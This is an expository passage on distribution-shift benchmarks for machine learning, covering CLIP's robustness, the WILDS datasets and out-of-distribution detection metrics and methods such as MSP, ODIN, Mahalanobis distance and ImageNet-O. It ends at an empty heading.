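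If accuracy on the ordinary test predicts accuracy on the shifted test almost perfectly, the two tests rank models in nearly the same order, and the shifted test adds little for someone choosing between them. A test for harmful shortcuts should include a shift that makes the shortcut fail, so that models that depend on it score below the rest. A near-perfect correlation could mean that none of the models use the shortcut, that they all do, or that the shortcut still works under the shift.

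In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared 12 versions of ResNet-50 trained mainly on unlabelled photographs. The best three on ImageNet were also the best three on ImageNetV2, in the same order. On ImageNet-R, the leader, DINO, fell to seventh with 18.9% accuracy, while MoCo rose from third to first with 24.4%, although the two had been less than a percentage point apart on ImageNet. Extra training data cannot explain why the top three changed on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2, since all 12 models had learned from ImageNet alone.

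### CLIP and its training data

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP was far more accurate on several natural shifts than earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. It classifies a picture by picking the class whose written description matches best, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop.

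Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the text used in training, the text used to name the classes, the training objective, the number of images and the kind of images. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a CLIP-style model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. Both roughly followed the usual relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data, so learning from text did not explain CLIP's robustness.

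Fang and colleagues also trained a network without a language model, using 15 million captioned Flickr images that are more varied than ImageNet. The network learned first from the images alone, then from class labels that the researchers assigned by searching the captions for class names. It was about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same data. They concluded that a more diverse set of training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors added little or nothing. Text had helped indirectly, because captions let OpenAI use hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

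The best CLIP-style model in the experiment with the recovered text classified only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about half the accuracy of a small CLIP model from OpenAI. Text might matter more at higher accuracy. Still, the experiment's result is consistent with the earlier finding that only a different kind of data moves models off the line.

Effective robustness also means something slightly different for CLIP. For a model trained on ImageNet, the ordinary test set is familiar and ImageNetV2 is the shift. CLIP was not trained specifically for either, so a smaller gap between them is less surprising. Similarly, when Miller and colleagues used ImageNet models to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10, the models' accuracies on the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets were closer than usual. Some of an ordinary classifier's drop in accuracy evidently comes from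 learning the peculiarities of one dataset. Fang and colleagues cite work showing that effective robustness declines almost steadily as engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on the ordinary training set.

### Renditions in web data

If CLIP's robustness comes from varied training data, the reason may simply be that the data includes the kinds of picture that the test sets treat as unfamiliar. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, for near-duplicates of images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. About 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no close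 match.

They then removed 8.3 million of about 200 million LAION images, taking out every image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. A CLIP model trained on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to get about 14%. Close copies of the test images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

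The pruned collection still contained many other drawings. Removing sketches that resemble a test picture of a dog leaves sketches of cats and chairs, from which a model can learn what drawings look like in general. A year later, several of the same researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They trained programs to sort the rest and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection.

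They used these programs to select 57 million images, almost all of them natural, and trained CLIP from scratch on them. They compared this model with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the photograph test sets. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned sets.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
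|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Its effective robustness on renditions was also much lower. Most of CLIP's success with drawings had therefore come from training on drawings, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training had not solved the problem of generalizing to an unseen style. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so the variety of web photographs seems to help with new photographs.

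Some learning carried over between styles, since models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The comparison with a random sample may also overstate the effect of pure renditions, because strict filtering also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages. But replacing natural images with pictures classified as renditions restored the lost accuracy, which is more direct evidence of that effect.

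Renditions are out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet, where they make up roughly 1% of the training images, but usually not for one trained on LAION, where they make up an estimated 8% to 14%. A LAION-trained model's high score on ImageNet-R, like a high score on ImageNet-C, is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a style missing from its training data. The gap between the model trained only on natural images and the model trained on a random sample stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the gap to persist with larger collections, but they did not have enough cleanly sorted images to test this.

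## WILDS and shifts taken from deployed uses

Few deployed systems need to recognize renditions of objects, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how a classifier would perform in a clinic. The ten WILDS datasets come from applications where people already use machine learning or would like to. Koh and colleagues chose them with advice from specialists in each field, looking for shifts that resembled a real use and made standard models perform much worse. They also wanted training data from several sources, so that a model had some chance of learning what varies between them.

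Every example in WILDS has metadata recording its domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Koh and colleagues used these domains to split the data into training and test sets. The table gives their results for ordinary training.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Metric | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
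| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospitals | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment cells received | Experimental batches | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's laboratory results | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in field photographs | Places and dates | Accuracy averaged over domains | 63.3 | 49.6 |
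| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
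| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. This suits conservationists, who often care most about the rare ones.

Koh and colleagues describe both kinds of shift with one formula. If $P_d$ is the distribution of data from domain $d$, the training and test data are mixtures with different weights:

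$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in the training data. The first five datasets in the table are of this kind. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data. CivilComments is the only dataset with subpopulation shift alone, and the last four datasets combine both kinds of shift.

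Worst-group scoring suits subpopulation shift because nobody knows what the group proportions will be in use. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies weighted by those proportions, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, whatever the proportions are. This guarantee holds only while accuracy within each group stays the same, which it didn't on the satellite images in FMoW. On images from the training years, 2002 to 2013, the model was right more often for Africa (69.1%) than for the Americas (61.4%). On images from 2016 onwards, accuracy fell by about six points for the Americas and by more than half for Africa. A fairness check on data from the training years would have shown no disadvantage for Africa.

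### Harder data or unfamiliar data

A model may score lower in a new domain because the domain is unfamiliar or because its examples would be hard for any model. In GlobalWheat, a model trained on European wheat fields scored 77.1% on other photographs from the same sites and 51.2% on fields in other parts of the world. Some of that drop may reflect harder images, because wheat grows more densely in some regions and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart.

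To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test photographs into the training set in place of European ones, so the set stayed the same size. They then tested the new and original models on the other half. The new model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%. Because the test photographs were the same for both, their difficulty can't explain the 14-point gap, so unfamiliarity accounts for at least half of the original 26-point drop. Its share may be larger, because the new model had to cover both sets of regions with the same amount of training data.

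A similar control kept a dataset of New York police stops out of WILDS. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon really had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location, which would have looked like a distribution shift without the control. But training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. Those groups also made up more than 90% of the stops, so they were not underrepresented. Koh and colleagues suspected that the records for these groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

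Some gaps in the table are better controlled than others. RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap have the control just described. For iWildCam and Py150, Koh and colleagues randomly assigned many cameras and repositories to training or testing, so neither side should be harder on average. For CivilComments and Amazon, the "in-distribution" figure is the overall average, and the other figure is for the groups or reviewers on which the model does worst.

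### Tumours in slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 has about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model decides whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, and a fourth supplies validation data for choosing settings. The fifth is for testing, and Koh and colleagues picked it because its patches looked the most different. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides, which changes the colours.

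Accuracy was 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. As a control, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Adding that one slide recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that the model had done poorly because it had not been trained on that hospital's slides.

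Accuracy on the test hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points when Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between methods on this dataset may be due to chance. They therefore ask for ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most of the other datasets.

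A hospital would install one network, though, so it would get that network's performance rather than the average of ten. Some of the networks did well everywhere, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them using data from the training and validation hospitals. Averaging also does not remove the problem when choosing between designs. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between models on the new hospital's slides, and it remained after they averaged each model over ten runs.

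### Toxic comments and the worst-off group

CivilComments has about 450,000 comments on online news articles. At least ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and others marked which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Toxicity classifiers are known to mistakenly learn that mentioning certain groups is a sign of toxicity.

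Koh and colleagues split each of the eight groups into toxic and non-toxic comments and scored a model by its lowest accuracy on any of the 16 parts. Without this split, two groups could have the same accuracy even if the model wrongly removed harmless comments about one and missed abuse of the other.

With ordinary training, average accuracy was 92.2% and worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Much of this gap arises because toxic comments are rare. A model that labeled every comment non-toxic would have high average accuracy but score zero on the worst group. When Koh and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without using information about demographic groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%.

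A model trained to balance its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments still flagged about 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7% of those that mentioned Christians. Some of this gap might reflect disagreement among the human judges rather than a fault in the model. Koh and colleagues could not run their usual control because less than 4% of the training comments mentioned Black people, which was too few to train a separate model.

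A common safeguard is to have a classifier pass doubtful cases to a human moderator. Koh and colleagues cite work by Jones and others showing that this can make accuracy on minority groups even worse. This can happen when the classifier assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

### Three alternatives to ordinary training

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average error over all training examples and ignores which domain they came from. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use the domains:

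- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different means or correlations in different domains.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty when the best final classification step, given those features, differs between domains.
- Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) concentrates on whichever domain currently has the highest error.

Group DRO has the simplest formula. For a model $f$ and a measure of error $\ell$, it looks for

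$$\min_f \max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

The table gives out-of-distribution scores for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
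| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |

CivilComments is the only clear success, and most of the gain there came from rebalancing. All three methods sampled equally from each group, and rebalancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone reached 69.2%. On Camelyon17, the best settings found for both CORAL and IRM used the smallest penalty tried, which suggests that the penalties were not helping.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had just reached the same conclusion on other datasets in their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They suspected that many published gains came from weak baselines and inconsistent tuning. Tuning is awkward in domain generalization because researchers are not supposed to have data from the test domain. Some papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, and the researchers may have chosen them by looking at test results.

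Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared test program with seven image datasets and nine training methods, one of them ordinary training. They gave every method the same network, the same augmentation and 20 random choices of settings for each test domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the other eight methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways they used to choose settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best earlier results they listed on four standard datasets, which they attributed to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning.

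Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue. When the researchers chose settings using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only data from the training domains, both scored about 52%. IRM could ignore the misleading colour, but only with settings that nobody would have known to choose without data from the test domain.

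Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility of better methods and questioned their own datasets, several of which test whether a model trained on photographs can recognize cartoons or sketches. They pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label some, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. WILDS included such a dataset, and the specialized methods did no better on it than standard training.

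One possible reason is that the penalties interfere with learning the task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that minimizing error and a penalty together leaves a model with more errors on its training domains, and that the extra errors carry over to new domains. Its remedy is to reduce the penalty only as far as possible without raising training error.

### Unlabelled data and larger models

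A hospital that buys a tumour detector will have plenty of its own slides but few that a pathologist has labelled. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, while keeping the original labelled data and scoring. They tested methods that match features across domains, train on a model's own predictions, or learn from unlabelled data before training on the labelled examples.

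Most of these methods did no better than ordinary training, although nearly all of them had helped on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches. The clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, random colour changes and other standard augmentation raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because the colour changes imitate differences in staining. SwAV, which first learns to group similar unlabelled images, reached 91.4% using unlabelled patches from the test hospital. That is close to its 92.3% on the familiar hospitals, so the test hospital's patches can't be much harder to classify. Its results also varied much less between runs. But these successes depended on image augmentation, and Sagawa and colleagues had no equally good way to vary text or molecules.

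When Sagawa and colleagues tested true labels for the extra images in the land use and wildlife datasets, the labels helped far more than any of these methods. On FMoW, where the extra satellite images came from the test years, labeling them raised the accuracy of ordinary training in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%. On iWildCam, labels for images from additional cameras raised the score from 32.2 to 44.0. On CivilComments, labels for many more comments raised worst-group accuracy by less than three points. Someone deploying a model in a new place would probably do best to label some data there, but more data with the same mix of groups may do little for a neglected group.

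Larger pretrained models have since scored higher. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list of published results, gives 2022 scores of 41.4 for a large vision transformer with ordinary training and 46 for FLYP, a way of fine-tuning CLIP. FLYP's score on unfamiliar cameras nearly equals the original ResNet-50's score on familiar ones. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar cameras may remain, however, because a larger model probably does better on familiar cameras too. Koh and colleagues asked researchers to report both scores for this reason.

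For the tumour patches, Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists a 2024 result of 95.4%. Ordinary training with augmentation designed for the task reached 92.1%, so high accuracy did not require a new training principle. All these scores come from the same ten slides at one hospital, and Koh and colleagues warned against overfitting to it. After several years of published attempts, a score of 95% there is weaker evidence of accuracy at other hospitals than it would have been in 2020.

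*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports related problems with iWildCam and FMoW. Minor changes to the training settings improved the ordinary baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW, so some reported gains over the original baseline may come only from better tuning. On iWildCam, scores on the validation cameras were only weakly correlated with scores on the test cameras, so choosing the model that does best on one set of new cameras is a poor way to find the best model for another.

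### Evidence about real deployments

Researchers still use the WILDS datasets, often to test tools for finding failures. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) uses data from Camelyon17's hospitals to test a program that audits medical classifiers. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) applies the same approach to cryptocurrency transactions and gives separate scores for later dates, new protocols and other kinds of novelty.

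*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses CivilComments and Amazon to check that a warning signal does not trigger when a shift is harmless. It treats both as robust tasks, although Koh and colleagues included them because of their large performance gaps. Both views may be right, because those gaps are between average performance and performance on the worst-off groups or users, and an overall measure can miss them.

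No published study seems to have compared models' WILDS scores with how the same models later performed in use, so the case for the suite's relevance rests on its resemblance to real applications, which varies. The slides, comments and photographs are real, and Koh and colleagues cite other studies in which medical models did worse at new hospitals and commercial speech recognition did worse for Black speakers. But the researchers simplified the suite's tasks. Pathologists need to know how far a patient's cancer has spread, and tumour is usually much rarer on a slide than in Camelyon17's patches, half of which contain it. An accuracy of 70% on those patches therefore can't be converted into a rate of missed cancers.

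Camelyon17 also gives some direct evidence on whether a test at one site predicts performance at another. The same networks averaged 84.9% accuracy at one unfamiliar hospital and 70.3% at a second. The results differed partly because the researchers had chosen settings to suit the first hospital and had picked the second because its slides looked unusual. Even so, a buyer who saw only the first result would have expected about half the errors that occurred at the second hospital. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites WILDS in arguing that the conditions of a test are part of any claim based on it. Its example is automated driving, where applying a result from certain roads and weather to others requires further evidence.

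WILDS cannot show how often shifts cause failures, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which model performance barely fell. One was BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Koh and colleagues found no substantial drop across changes in weather, time or location when models had to identify which kinds of object appeared in an image. Other researchers had found drops on the same dataset when models had to locate or outline objects, which is closer to what a self-driving car needs.

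## How out-of-distribution detection is tested in image classifiers

Unlike the examples in WILDS, a teapot shown to a classifier of dogs, cats and foxes has no correct label that even a better model could give, so the system needs some way to flag it. Researchers test this by mixing inputs from unknown classes with ordinary ones and measuring how well an anomaly score separates the two.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* introduced the test design that later work followed in 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on one dataset and used a second dataset, with different subjects, as the anomalies. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for example, they used photographs of scenes. Earlier studies of deep classifiers had often relied on poor or private datasets, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,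 and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and reusing public ones made such tests easier to run. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tied their work to AI safety more directly than most later benchmark papers, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on mistakes that systems make without warning.

A classifier's confidence can be misleading as a probability but still useful for ranking images. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, so a threshold could still separate most of the noise from the digits.

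### Measuring the separation

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score $A$ than a randomly chosen ordinary input:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\left(A(x_{\text{out}}) > A(x_{\text{in}})\right)$$

A perfect detector scores 100% and a random one 50%.

Suppose a detector gives five ordinary photographs anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and gives two anomalies scores of 6 and 9. There are ten ways to pair an anomaly with an ordinary photograph. The anomaly has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUROC is 90%.

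The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, depends on how common anomalies are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. In the example, a threshold just below 9 flags one input, which is an anomaly, so precision is 100%. The detector needs a threshold below 6 to catch the second anomaly, but it then also flags the photograph that scored 8, and precision falls to two in three. Averaging the two precisions gives an AUPR of about 83%. In a large test with the same mix of inputs, a random detector would have an AUPR of about 29%, the share of anomalies in the test.

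The third measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, has two definitions. Some researchers count anomalies as the positives and report the share of ordinary inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. Others count ordinary inputs as the positives and report the share of anomalies that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of the ordinary inputs. In the example, the first definition gives 20%, because catching both anomalies means flagging one of the five ordinary photographs. The second gives 50%, because accepting all five ordinary photographs means missing one of the two anomalies. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

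### One anomaly in a thousand

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other. In their test with CIFAR-10 and scene images, two thirds of the images were anomalies. Most deployed systems would probably encounter a much smaller share.

Suppose that one input in a thousand is an anomaly, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies while flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is about 99%. But the share of its alarms that are real is only

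$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.9\%$$

Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 ordinary inputs, or about 53 false alarms for every anomaly it caught. With a higher threshold that flagged only 0.1% of ordinary inputs, it would still raise about 100 false alarms and would catch only about 58 of the anomalies.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A second photograph takes little effort, but if every alarm goes to a specialist, the specialist may soon stop paying attention. AUROC does not measure this workload, because it does not depend on how common anomalies are.

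### Five anomaly scores

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged and compute a score from its outputs or internal features. The table lists five of the best-known scores, written so that a higher value means a less familiar input. As before, $z_k$ is the logit (raw score) for class $k$, and $p_k$ is its softmax probability.

| Detector | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $-\max_k p_k(x)$ |
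| ODIN | $-\max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T)$ |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k(x)$ |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_k\, (h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)$ |

ODIN comes from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It first divides the raw scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

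$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

With a temperature of 10, the toy classifier's confidence that its picture shows a dog falls from 84% to 39%. Ordinary softmax pushes many images close to 100%, where the differences between them nearly vanish, and a high temperature preserves those differences. ODIN also changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence:

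$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x; T)\right)$$

ODIN slightly alters each image in a way that tends to raise the classifier's confidence more for images of known classes than for anomalies. In one test on CIFAR-10, it cut the share of missed anomalies from 34.7% to 4.3% while still accepting 95% of ordinary images.

However, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each set of anomalies. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produced a separate value of $\varepsilon$ for every anomaly set in the benchmark. Someone deploying a classifier would not have such images for tuning. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of anomalies for tuning seemed to matter little, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

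Maximum logit and energy use information that the softmax discards. The toy classifier is 84% confident about both an image with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 and an image with raw scores of 14, 12 and 11, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The maximum logit is 4 for the first image and 14 for the second. Maximum logit also helps when two classes look alike. An image with raw scores of 10, 10 and 1 gets a confidence of only 50%, even though it strongly resembles something in the training data. When one raw score is much larger than the rest, energy is almost the same as maximum logit.

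Mahalanobis distance uses $h(x)$, the list of features in the network's last hidden layer. The engineer computes the average features $\mu_k$ of each class in the training data and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that variation. If an image differs from the nearest average in only one feature, by 2 units, the score is 1 when that feature typically varies by 2 units and 16 when it typically varies by 0.5.

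### Training on sample anomalies

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and two colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The engineer collects a set of sample anomalies $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\left[\ell(f(x'), u)\right]$$

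Here $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

If a classifier is trained without sample anomalies, the test measures whether its scores happen to separate known classes from everything else. If it is trained with them, the result also depends on how closely the test anomalies resemble the samples. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that training with sample anomalies helped mainly when the test anomalies were similar to them. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on two anomaly sets, one much like the samples, compared with 80.3% for MSP. On more distant anomalies, such as digits and textures, it reached 81.4%, and several methods that used no sample anomalies did better.

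A related approach adds an "anything else" class to the classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network was good at assigning bottles and cans to the extra class but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

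Outlier Exposure can also make a classifier less robust. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with it and found that accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted images of known classes. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images seems to have made it worse at classifying unusual images that belonged to known classes.

### ImageNet-O

By 2019 researchers were testing ImageNet classifiers with anomalies such as textures, scenes and synthetic blobs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues objected that a detector could recognize some of these from local image statistics, without using what the picture showed. They wanted anomalies that differed from ImageNet photographs only in their subject.

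Researchers built ImageNet-O from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection made by the same process as the 1,000-class ImageNet. They removed the 1,000 classes, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images, and kept those it assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence. From these they selected 2,000 clear images by hand. For example, ImageNet-O has pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not one of the 1,000 classes, although triceratops is.

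The test mixes these anomalies with ordinary validation photographs from 200 classes. Anomalies make up about a sixth of the images, so a random detector would have an AUPR of about 16.7%. ResNet-50 with MSP scored 16.2%. As with ImageNet-A, the filter guaranteed that ResNet-50 would fail, so DenseNet-121's score of 16.1% is more informative. The best network tested, a vision transformer, reached 24.8%.

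Other detectors did little better. Maximum logit was slightly worse than MSP on average across more than ten networks. Hendrycks and colleagues left out ODIN because it needed anomalies for tuning, and Outlier Exposure because its inventors could not get it to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

### Known objects among the anomalies

An anomaly test also depends on the anomalies being from unknown classes, but many of those used in ImageNet tests belonged to known ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common anomaly sets for objects in ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

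| Anomaly set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlapped, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Other images contained an object from a known class, such as a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes. The original ImageNet-O test used only 200 classes, so fewer of its images would have contained a class the model was supposed to label.

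These errors put better classifiers at a disadvantage. One supposed anomaly showed a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently labelled the oranges, which counted as a failure, while a weaker ResNet-50 succeeded by calling the picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the share of missed anomalies sometimes fell by more than half. On Species, it fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, so the errors had also made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

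Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any in which a known object was even partly visible. Some of the classes are very hard to detect. The best combination they found, Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often labelled as sea lions. It also missed 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

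Their definition suits the evaluation of ImageNet classifiers, but it would work poorly for a vehicle's camera, because an unknown object in the road is important no matter how many known objects surround it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 simple tests with artificial images, such as the plain black or white ones that a broken or covered camera might produce. Although Mahalanobis distance can do best on difficult photographs, it failed more than one of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one ConvNeXt network, it missed every black image and every white one, while MSP caught them all.

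### Rankings that change with the test

Papers introducing a new detector usually reported that it beat the earlier ones. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) checked such claims in *No True State-of-the-Art?* by comparing detectors on 16 pairs of ordinary and anomalous datasets, with the same training procedure and no anomalies for tuning. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only three when they trained the networks on a tenth of the data. They attributed the change to the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance, which takes a lot of data to estimate well.

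They also built two toy datasets to show that no type of score is better in general. Each has two classes of points on a plane, and the classifier draws a line between them. In the first dataset, the anomalies lie far from both the training points and the line. A classifier becomes more confident further from its line, so MSP rates every anomaly as less anomalous than the normal points and gets an AUROC of 0%. Measuring the distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the second dataset, the anomalies lie near the line, close to a few stray training points. MSP gets 100% on this dataset, and the distance score gets 32.5%. Which score works better therefore depends on where the anomalies fall, and an engineer usually can't know that in advance.

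### OpenOOD

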